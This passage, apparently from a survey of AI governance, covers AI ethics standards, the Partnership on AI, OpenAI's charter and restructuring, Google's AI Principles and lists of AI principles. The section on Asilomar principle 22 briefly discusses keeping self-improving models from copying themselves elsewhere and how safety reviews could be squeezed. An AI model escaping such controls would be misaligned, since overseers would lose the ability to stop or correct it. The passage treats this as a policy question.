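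Finally, the team looks for ways the robot might fail to meet the requirements and changes the design to make those failures less likely. Throughout, it records which values it considered and why it made its choices. The standard leaves the ranking of values to the company, so a company can follow every step and still rank them badly. But other people can see the ranking in the record and object to it.

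IEEE 7001-2021, whose working group Winfield chaired, deals only with transparency. It covers assisted-living robots and medical chatbots, among other systems, as *When Industry meets Trustworthy AI* (2024) notes. The standard has separate scales, from 0 to 5, for five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The scale for users is roughly this:

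| Level | What the resident gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | No explanation |
| 1 | A manual with general principles and example situations |
| 2 | Interactive training in which she can practise using the robot |
| 3 | A short answer when she asks why the robot has just done something |
| 4 | A short answer when she asks what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | Continuous explanations adapted to her needs |

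*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes two uses for these scales. The company can set targets before it builds the robot, perhaps level 3 for the resident and a higher level for accident investigators, who need detailed logs. An assessor can also grade a finished robot. If the robot comes with a manual and a training program but cannot explain why it just called the daughter, it reaches only level 2 and misses the target for the resident.

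The scales make vague promises of transparency easy to check, but the company still has to decide which level is high enough. The highest level is not always the best, since constant explanations might confuse a resident with dementia. Detailed logs give investigators more transparency, but they also record more of her private life.

### BS 8611 and ISO/IEC 42001

The British standard, BS 8611, came out in April 2016, before IEEE's first draft. It adapts hazard analysis, which engineers already used to stop machines from crushing or burning people. Designers list possible sources of ethical harm, including harm to people's psychological well-being and to society. They judge how likely and how serious each harm is, then reduce the worst risks. A care robot's designers might worry that a resident will believe the robot is fond of her, or that she will see fewer people.

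The BS 8611 approach is quicker than IEEE 7000 and more familiar to engineers. But designers who look only for harm may overlook what people want from a robot, and nobody has good figures for how likely someone is to lose their dignity. BS 8611 is also only guidance, so a company cannot get a certificate for following it.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets electrical standards, founded a joint committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, in 2017. Its best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must have an AI policy, staff with clear responsibilities, assessments of risks and of effects on people, internal audits, and a procedure for correcting mistakes. An outside auditor can certify that it meets these requirements.

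Amazon's cloud business announced one of these certificates in late 2024, and Anthropic announced one in January 2025. These announcements are the clearest evidence that companies have adopted any of the standards described here, though a certified company can still make an unsafe product.

There is less evidence for the IEEE series. ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 as a joint standard in 2022, but most reports of its use come from pilot projects and case studies. IEEE also developed its own certification programme for transparency, accountability and bias. *AI Certification* (2021) warned that this voluntary scheme would change what companies did only if customers recognised its mark or audits were compulsory. IEEE later launched the scheme as CertifAIEd, and Vienna's public utilities were among the first to try it.

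### European AI standards in 2026

In June 2021 CEN and CENELEC, two of the three official European standards bodies, set up a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. Its main job is to write harmonised standards for the EU AI Act, which the European Commission formally requested in 2023. When Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the standards' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

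The committee could not simply reuse ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act's rules on quality management. The European Commission explained that the ISO standard and the Act define risk differently, in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. ISO usually defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, in this case the organisation's own. The Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. If the care robot films visitors without their consent and few of them complain, the risk to the company's objectives may be small even though the harm to the visitors' privacy is considerable.

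By October 2025 the committee was so far behind that CEN and CENELEC announced special measures to speed it up, Prickett reports in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime*. One was to let a draft skip its final vote if the previous vote had gone well. The first standard, EN 18286, followed on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standard gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision citing it.

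EN 18286 covers how companies that supply high-risk AI, such as software for hiring or policing, control and document their work over a system's whole life. Following the standard gives a company a presumption of conformity only with the EU AI Act's quality-management rules. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first standards in a larger set, which will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, giving companies more time to prepare. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its researchers keep up to date, puts full application in 2028.

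### Criticisms and replies

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complains that industry dominates JTC 21. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) cites the group's finding that 54 of the 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 per cent. The Commission pointed to a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half. Both figures could be accurate, since some people who call themselves independent may work as consultants and some members may not have answered. Outsiders cannot check, because the committee does not publish its members' affiliations. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no list of them either.

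The Commission defended industry's role by saying that the work takes technical skill and that companies are the main users of the standards. Other interests do have some influence. An association of small businesses leads the group that wrote EN 18286, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to it from the beginning. The EU gives about €4.2 million a year in total to the four bodies that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, for their work on all standards. All this justifies giving companies many seats, but it doesn't justify concealing who fills them.

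Critics also complain that standards take too long. IEEE's project on bias began in 2017, before the first of OpenAI's GPT models, and its standard came out about two years after ChatGPT. Defenders can reply that agreement takes time and that a standard for a process goes out of date slowly. A team designing a chatbot today could follow IEEE 7000 as easily as one designing a care robot. This defense is weaker for the European standards, because companies need them to prepare for a law with fixed deadlines. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to speed up standard-setting and involve more small companies.

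Price is another obstacle. A cleaner who wants to know which rules the robot's maker follows would normally have to buy the document. iTeh, for example, sells EN 18286 as a PDF (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). Standards bodies rely on sales to pay for their work, although IEEE gives away much of its 7000 series. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest in free access to the law outweighs the reasons for withholding harmonised standards. The Commission accepts that this applies once the Official Journal has cited a standard, so people should now be able to get EN 18286 on request. It does not accept that the ruling covers drafts or the minutes of meetings.

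The objection that standards present value judgements as technical ones is harder to answer. Engineers can test how much weight a ladder will bear, but they cannot determine by testing how many unnecessary pictures of an old woman are acceptable.

The Commission defended the process to the Ombudsman, saying that it reviews each standard, that member states and the European Parliament can object to one after its citation, and that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. These checks are useful but come late. Someone who comments on a finished draft cannot see which alternatives the committee rejected or who argued against them. In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission that the 2024 judgment had left open whether the public interest also requires access to minutes and lists of participants. On 27 November, she asked the Commission to make the process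 more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

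## Organisations founded by technology companies and their backers

Technology companies fill many of the seats on standards committees. In the mid-2010s, they and wealthy investors also set up their own organisations to make AI safe and ethical. Five large companies formed a consortium, a group of investors founded a research laboratory as a charity, and Google and its subsidiary DeepMind set up internal ethics boards and adopted a code.

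### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI on 28 September 2016. Its two interim chairs were Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had started AI100, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. The founders wanted to "formulate best practices" and improve public understanding of AI, according to the press release in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016). They also published eight tenets of responsible development.

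The companies pledged money for several years but did not disclose how much. In Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*, Horvitz promised a "fiercely independent" organisation whose board would balance companies with outsiders. Fortune (2016) reported that each company would have one of ten seats. The board grew to twelve when Apple joined in January 2017, and the six outsiders included Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union and Jason Furman, Obama's former economic adviser. If such a board decides by majority, neither group can pass anything without a vote from the other, but only the companies can threaten to stop paying.

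Staff from member organisations met in working groups on subjects such as safety-critical systems, fairness and jobs. The Partnership's own employees wrote most of the resulting papers and rarely disclosed which members had contributed. Members do not have to follow the Partnership's recommendations, and it has no inspectors or power to issue fines.

The subjects on which the Partnership took positions show the limits of consensus among its members. In 2019 it opposed using risk-assessment tools like COMPAS, which none of its founding companies was known for selling, to decide whom to detain before trial. Amazon and Microsoft did sell facial recognition, and the Partnership published an educational guide on that subject but took no position.

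The digital-rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership over this and other matters in October 2020, about a year after joining. Its resignation letter complained that civil society's role was shrinking and that the Partnership had not changed its member companies' attitudes or got them to consult outside groups systematically. Access Now also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and saw no prospect of the Partnership supporting one.

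Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* that changing an industry takes time and that the programmes were only two years old. She cited Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a contest to detect faked video, and claimed that the Partnership had influenced some companies' work on fairness, but would not name them. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership chose the issues where it could do the most good. By then, more than half of its roughly 100 members were non-profit groups. That majority did little to help Access Now, because a body that seeks consensus between people who sell a product and people who want to ban it will usually stay silent.

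The Partnership has since grown to 126 partners in 16 countries as of 2024, according to Wikipedia's article *Partnership on AI*. Its voluntary 2023 framework on AI-made images and video asked slightly more of companies than earlier papers had, because signatories, including OpenAI and TikTok, agreed to publish case studies of how they applied it. In September 2025 it published voluntary advice on detecting AI agents' failures while the agents are running, and recommended closer monitoring when an agent's actions are hard to undo.

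In September 2026 OpenAI revealed that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" such cooperation. Competitors may publish advice together, but they risk breaking competition law if they agree to delay their products. A consortium with stricter rules would therefore need a government's help, even if every member wanted the rules.

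### OpenAI's founding and its Charter

OpenAI began as a charity with no shareholders. Its founding statement of 11 December 2015 named Elon Musk and Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, as co-chairs. According to OpenAI (2015), they and other backers, including Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business, had committed $1 billion, but the laboratory expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. Donations eventually totalled roughly $130 million. Musk gave $38 million of that, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

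OpenAI's founders argued that AI should be spread widely so that no single company or government controlled it. They strongly encouraged researchers to publish their papers and code, and promised to share any patents with the world. They knew the obvious objection, that publishing a dangerous system also gives it to people who would misuse it. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the results. Musk answered "Yup". The public statement had hinted at the same limit. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which copied the statement on the day it was released, describes AI as "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own page the sentence now ends at "as possible", without "safely".

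In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, which defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and stated that the organisation's primary duty was to humanity. OpenAI also said it expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns.

In the Charter's most unusual clause, OpenAI commits to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

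Suppose a rival has a 60 per cent chance of building AGI in that time and wants to spend six months on safety tests. If OpenAI is close behind, the rival may skip the tests for fear of losing its lead. If OpenAI instead lends the rival its staff and computers, the rival can take the six months. But this works only if OpenAI admits that it is behind and judges the rival to be safety-conscious, and a company in a close race has strong reasons not to do either. A third laboratory without such a clause could also carry on racing.

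### From charity to public benefit corporation

Donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI wanted, so in 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary whose first investors could earn at most 100 times their money. The non-profit would get anything beyond that. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* defended the cap as a way to avoid an incentive to "capture value without bound" by releasing something catastrophically dangerous. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary and had the right to govern any AGI. The company's licence to Microsoft, its main investor, did not cover AGI.

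The board had the legal power to remove the chief executive, and in November 2023 it dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its non-profit's control of the commercial arm. The commercial arm would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh profit against a stated public purpose, while the non-profit would run charitable projects in fields such as health and education. Former employees and others campaigned against the plan. OpenAI (2025) said in a letter to California's attorney general that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with the law, but it dropped the plan to end the non-profit's control.

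The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the most influence over what followed, because state law requires them to supervise charities. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case were "all of humanity". In October 2025 both agreed not to oppose a revised plan, in return for a long list of commitments.

### Which of OpenAI's commitments survived

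| Commitment | Position in 2026 | What backs it |
|---|---|---|
| The non-profit controls the company | Partly kept | Special voting shares; agreements with two states |
| The mission comes before profit | Kept for safety and security decisions only | The company's certificate of incorporation |
| OpenAI will stop and assist a safer rival | Still in the Charter | A duty to publish the Charter and use its principles |
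| Investors' returns have a cap | Abolished | – |
| The non-profit governs AGI | Abolished | – |
| OpenAI publishes most of its research | Largely abandoned | – |

The strongest protection is in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which binds its directors. On safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. They cannot weigh lost revenue when deciding whether to delay a model that might help someone make a pathogen. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) expresses regret that they can still weigh it when deciding whether to lobby against a safety bill.

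A Safety and Security Committee of the non-profit's board can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a member of that board. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also requires 21 days' notice before the non-profit consents to a change in the company's mission or control. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither party can end the agreement alone.

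The clause about assisting a rival has weaker legal support. California's agreement requires the company to publish the Charter. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) goes further, listing use of the Charter's principles among the conditions. But Not For Private Gain concluded that the clause did not legally bind the company because it is not in the certificate.

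In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five new principles, from "democratization" to "adaptability", and left the clause out. He wrote only that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer rival. That is probably a fair guess about OpenAI's intentions, but the Charter was still on its website in June, and the new list did not change the company's promises to the two states.

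In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings and found that the 2024 version dropped the word "safely" and no longer mentioned safety. The omission matters less than it might seem because the legally binding mission is in the non-profit's certificate of incorporation, not its tax return.

Critics doubt that the non-profit will use its powers. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because it had never imposed its values on the company. The board tried to in 2023 and failed, which supports his pessimism. The non-profit and the company have almost the same board members, so most directors would have to overrule themselves. Other shareholders can dismiss company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in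 a year.

The non-profit is also badly placed to slow the company down because almost all its wealth is in that company. Now called the OpenAI Foundation, it received a 26 per cent stake, then worth about $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or about 17 per cent a year. The campaigners feared that this would bias the safety committee towards speed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) put the foundation's holdings at the end of 2025 at $167 billion and its grants that year at about $41 million, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. The comparison is a little unfair, since the foundation had received its new stake only in October and shares are not cash.

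The first year under the new structure gives mixed evidence. Paul Christiano, who had won one of the small grants of 2015, joined the foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026. Сизов (2026) reported in Ukrainian, in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, that Christiano thought neither the industry nor OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Appointing such an open critic seems more than symbolic. Later that month OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI presented this as the company's own decision, so it does not show that the committee would overrule managers who wanted to go ahead.

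The committee also depends on the company's staff for information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July. OpenAI said the team still existed.

Musk had meanwhile sued to undo the conversion. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit origins (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). In June the company, by then valued at $852 billion, filed confidentially for a stock market listing (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). A listing would bring in many shareholders who never agreed to put the mission first, which would make the certificate of incorporation more important.

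### DeepMind's ethics bodies

Google never published the members, rules or decisions of the ethics board it had reportedly agreed to create when it bought DeepMind. In 2019 the Economist's magazine *1843* reported that the sale had included an agreement giving the board control over any AGI that DeepMind built. If so, the agreement resembled OpenAI's early structure, but outsiders could neither read nor enforce it. DeepMind also spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal status. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it.

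DeepMind Ethics & Society, a more public body, opened in October 2017. It paid for outside research and studied subjects such as privacy, fairness and the economic effects of AI. It could advise DeepMind but not stop a product. The unit started with about eight staff and planned to grow to 25 within a year. Its advisers were six unpaid outside fellows, including Nick Bostrom, the economist Diane Coyle and James Manyika of the consultancy McKinsey.

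DeepMind set up a panel of outside reviewers for its health business in 2016. At the time, the company was using the records of 1.6 million patients of a London hospital trust to develop an app for kidney disease, and in 2017 the British data regulator found that the trust had broken the law by sharing them. The reviewers could question staff and publish what they found, and their yearly reports both praised and criticised the company. In November 2018 Google took over the health business and closed the panel, and no law or contract gave patients a way to object.

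### Project Maven and Google's AI Principles

Google's best-known code of AI ethics began with a staff protest. In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven to develop software that identifies vehicles, people and other objects in drone video, so that analysts would not have to watch all of it. In March 2018 the press revealed that Google was helping. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that began "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June a senior manager told staff that Google would not renew the contract.

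Pichai published the AI Principles six days later. Seven were aims, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias. More important was a list of four things that Google would not build:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
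- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

Google would still work with armed forces on matters such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

It is unclear whether the list would have ruled out Maven. The software is allowed if its main purpose is to save analysts' time, but it arguably helps to injure people if officers use its results to choose targets. Google's own reviewers would have decided which description was right, and staff had no right to appeal.

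The list had some effect. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Defense Department cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some required security certifications. The Defense Department continued Maven with other contractors.

In March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on its AI principles. Thousands of employees objected to one member's views on transgender people and immigration, and Google dissolved the council within ten days of announcing it.

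On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list of forbidden uses, including the pledges on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Manyika, by then a senior Google executive, explained the change in a blog post. They cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead and that companies and governments should work together on national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but names no product that it will refuse to build. Hassabis had signed the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, and Manyika had advised DeepMind's ethics unit. In December 2025 the Defense Department made Google's Gemini the first model on its new AI platform for military and civilian staff.

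### The case for and against company-led bodies

Companies know things about their systems that outsiders do not. Kolter's committee can examine a model before its release, whereas the New York task force could not get a list of the software the city was using. Companies also employ many of the people best able to judge the risks, including most of the researchers who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They can act quickly, too. Google published a list of forbidden uses about three months after the first press reports on Maven, while governments in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing on a binding rule.

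Companies can also withdraw such commitments quickly. Google dropped its pledges on weapons in a blog post and closed the health panel by reorganising a business. Critics of "ethics washing" suspect that companies make such promises mainly to avoid regulation. The history of Maven fits that suspicion only partly, because Google gave up contracts. But it did so in 2018, when its staff were united and skilled engineers were hard to replace. Even if it made the pledges in good faith then, it dropped them in 2025, after competition had grown and military work had become more attractive.

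OpenAI's promises lasted longer where an outsider could enforce them. The cap on profits and the non-profit's right to govern AGI protected the public, but OpenAI and its investors could renegotiate them, and did. The safety committee's veto survived because two attorneys general demanded it, which they could do only because the founders had made OpenAI a charity in 2015. No official had comparable power over Google's principles or the Partnership's recommendations. A company that wants people to rely on its promises could voluntarily give someone that power, for example by writing a pledge into its certificate of incorporation and letting an independent body sue if the company breaks it. The company could not then easily correct a mistaken pledge, which is one reason companies prefer principles to enforceable pledges.

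## Lists of principles and how they were written

Like companies, governments, universities, trade unions and charities preferred principles to enforceable pledges, and they wrote their own lists, mostly after 2016. Many of the lists look alike, but they were written in quite different ways, which affected what they included. The Asilomar Principles were chosen by a vote at a conference, the Montreal Declaration was developed through public workshops, the Toronto Declaration was based on human rights law, and the AI4People framework was based on other lists.

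### A conference vote at Asilomar

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute followed its Puerto Rico conference with one at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. More than 100 people from AI, economics, law and philosophy attended. All three founders of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) gave talks or sat on panels, according to the centre's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017).

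The organisers of the Asilomar meeting wanted to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they first read existing reports on AI, listed the opinions they found and combined those that overlapped. They surveyed the participants before the meeting and revised the list. At the meeting, small groups discussed the list, added principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then asked all the participants about every version. The final list has 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of participants.

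When a principle needs 90% approval, 11 opponents among 100 voters can block it. This favours general wording that few people object to and that leaves open who must act. The 2015 letter on autonomous weapons had called for a ban, but in principle 18 the Asilomar participants agreed only that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided". A government could accept that principle and keep building the weapons if it believed its rivals were responsible for the arms race.

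Five of the 23 principles that passed the vote deal with "longer-term issues", and one of these calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact. The choice of participants probably explains the inclusion of long-run risk better than the voting does, since the organisers had founded their institute because of such risks.

People could also support the same principle for opposite reasons. Principle 19 warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed because he dislikes unjustified assumptions. But it bothered him that the principle seemed to imply that superhuman AI might arrive very soon, since he was much more worried about lost jobs and terrorists. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville concluded from the principle that researchers should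 assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that. Both men signed, so counting signatures would overstate how much they agreed.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) now has 5,720 signatures, including 1,797 from AI and robotics researchers. The signatories include Demis Hassabis, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who went on to lead competing laboratories. By signing, they agreed with principle 5, that developers should cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards". Principle 23 allows people to develop superintelligence if they do it for the benefit of all humanity, but the institute called for a prohibition in a 2025 statement.

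### What two of the principles would require

Principle 8 concerns software that courts already use. If an autonomous system takes any part in a judicial decision, it should provide "a satisfactory explanation auditable by a competent human authority".

To comply, the maker of a risk score like COMPAS would have to record the answers behind each score and show how much each one raised or lowered it. It would also have to let someone with enough statistical knowledge check this account against the program. The company could limit access to a court's own expert, but it could not keep the formula entirely secret. This disclosure would have been enough to settle the argument about which answers went into COMPAS scores.

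Yet the company could do all this without narrowing the racial gap in wrong scores, because an unfair score can be explained accurately. The principle also gives the defendant no right to see the explanation. And the company might argue that its product is not an "autonomous system", since a judge makes the decision.

Principle 22 concerns systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. Developers must put them under "strict safety and control measures". A company that used each of its models to design and train the next would have to test every new model before letting it work on its successor, run it on computers from which it could not copy itself elsewhere, and give a person the power to stop the process. None of these measures appears in the principle, so the company would choose them and decide whether they were strict.

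They could also become harder to keep up. If the first new model took 12 months to build and each later one took half as long as the one before, the fourth would take six weeks. A two-month safety review would add a sixth to the time for the first model but take longer than building the fourth. The company would feel the most pressure to shorten the review just when its systems were improving fastest. The wording also leaves a gap, because a model built as a general programming assistant might turn out to be good at improving AI without having been designed for it.

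Both principles give developers sensible guidance, but neither includes a test that a product could fail, whereas a robot can fail to reach level 3 on IEEE's transparency scale.

### Public workshops in Montreal

The Université de Montréal also began with a draft, but asked the public to change it. Nine researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Joëlle Pineau, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory in Montréal, wrote a preliminary declaration based on seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. They presented it on 3 November 2017. *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Dilhac, Abrassart and colleagues, 2018) explains that the team kept the draft very simple so that others could interpret and complete it.

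More than 500 people, including experts, people from industry and ordinary citizens, then took part in 15 workshops between February and October 2018. According to openparliament.ca, the philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac, one of the project's two scientific directors, told Canadian members of parliament that most of the events were in Quebec, with some in Paris and Brussels.

The participants discussed scenarios set in 2025, such as self-driving cars sharing the road or a company reorganising its workforce. They identified the ethical problems, then recommended steps to take between 2018 and 2020 to address them. Other people filled in an online questionnaire or sent in papers.

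Mila's *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reports that the university published the final version on 4 December 2018. The declaration has ten principles, divided into 62 more detailed statements. As a result of the workshops, justice became two principles, one on equity and one on diversity. Worries raised there about whether people could trust AI led to a principle of prudence, and worries about energy and raw materials led to one on the environment. Many statements deal with everyday matters that the Asilomar participants left out. For instance, people should be able to disconnect from digital services in their private lives, and chatbot users should be able to tell easily that they are not talking to a person.

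Workshops tend to make a list longer. The Montreal Declaration did not need the approval of 90 per cent of participants, as the Asilomar principles did, so it could include the concerns of many groups and be more definite. The Asilomar participants wanted to avoid an arms race, while the Montreal Declaration states that "the decision to kill must always be made by human beings".

A longer list is also more likely to contradict itself. One statement is that AI research should "remain open and accessible to all", while another is that access to an algorithm should be restricted if dangerous misuse is likely. The authors foresaw such conflicts and explained that no principle ranks above another and that each limits the others. A laboratory with a dangerous program would still have to decide how much to share.

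The glossary defines a reliable system as one that succeeds between 51 and 100 per cent of the time. Under the principle of responsibility, it is unreasonable to blame the people behind a system that is "proven to be reliable" and was used as intended. Read literally, the two passages would excuse the makers of a medical program that was wrong 49 times in 100. This was surely unintentional, but a lawyer drafting a statute would probably have caught it.

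None of the 62 statements mentions superintelligence or human extinction, although Bengio had signed the Asilomar Principles. The scenarios were set only seven years ahead, so participants had little reason to raise either subject.

*Global AI Ethics Documents* (Schiff, Laas and colleagues, 2022) summarises a sceptical argument by Daniel Greene, Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Luke Stark that public engagement on AI principles served mainly to rubber-stamp ideas experts already favoured. The Montreal workshops are evidence against the strongest version of this argument, because the list changed. But experts chose the seven starting values, six of which survive in recognisable form, and experts also wrote the final text. Some people asked the organisers whether writing principles for AI was a way of condoning it. The organisers recorded the question fairly, but someone who wanted less AI altogether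 could have little influence in a process meant to guide its development.

### Human rights law and medical ethics

Amnesty International and Access Now published the Toronto Declaration in May 2018 at a conference in Toronto. They started with treaties against discrimination that most states had already ratified and worked out what these meant for machine learning, rather than first asking which values people shared. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024) points out that the declaration defines discrimination at length, as international law does, while most other documents use the word without defining it.

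Starting from law makes it clearer who must do what. States have binding duties under the treaties, and companies have a recognised, though usually not binding, responsibility to respect human rights. A state that wanted its courts to use a risk score would have to check for discriminatory effects before and during its use, publish enough information for outsiders to examine it, and give a wrongly scored defendant a remedy. The state could not excuse discriminatory effects by showing that nobody had intended them, because the law covers effects as well as intentions.

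But the declaration is limited by its choice of rights. It covers equality and discrimination, so it offers little to someone worried about electricity use or superintelligence.

AI4People, a project of the European think tank Atomium, used the most bookish method of the four. A committee under the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi took six existing lists, including the Asilomar Principles, the first draft of the Montreal Declaration and the House of Lords committee's five principles. It found 47 principles in them and published its framework in late 2018. The committee sorted the 47 under four headings that medical ethicists have used since the 1970s:

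- beneficence, or doing good
- non-maleficence, or avoiding harm
- autonomy, or respecting people's power to decide for themselves
- justice.

Some of the 47 principles did not fit under the first four headings, so the committee added a fifth, explicability. Explicability means that people should be able to understand how a system works and know who is responsible for it.

Five principles are much easier to remember than 47, but merging the lists lost some of their content. The committee left out Asilomar's five principles on research, including one on cooperation between competing teams on safety. It also grouped privacy with caution about AI's future capabilities under avoiding harm, although a leaked address and an uncontrollable machine are problems of very different scale. A merged list also keeps the gaps in its sources. According to Schiff and colleagues, Floridi and his colleague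 Josh Cowls themselves noted that the six lists lacked geographic, cultural and social diversity.

Principles borrowed from medicine also fit programming less well than they seem to, because a doctor has a duty to a particular patient, while a programmer works for an employer and may never meet the people a system affects.

### Counting the documents

By 2019 there were so many lists that researchers began to count them. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of the Swiss university ETH Zurich published the best-known count that September. Vayena had also helped write the AI4People framework.

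"The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines" (2019) compares 84 documents that set out principles for AI. Four web pages that collect such documents supplied 27. Google searches for six English phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", added 28 from the first 200 results for each. References in these documents led to 17 more, and another 12 turned up before the researchers stopped on 23 April 2019. One researcher labelled every relevant passage, and two then sorted the 1,180 labels about ethics into 11 principles.

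| Principle | Documents, out of 84 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | 71% |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% |
| Beneficence | 41 | 49% |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% |
| Trust | 28 | 33% |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Five appeared in more than half, and Jobin and her co-authors saw this as an emerging convergence. But they found that the documents differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice.

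Later researchers counted more documents and got similar results. The 2021 edition of Stanford's AI Index counted 117 published from 2015 to 2020. Corrêa and colleagues combined two existing collections with their own searches and analysed 200 documents from 37 countries, almost a third of them published in 2018. They sorted the contents into 17 principles. The top five were much the same as before, with reliability and safety now among them.

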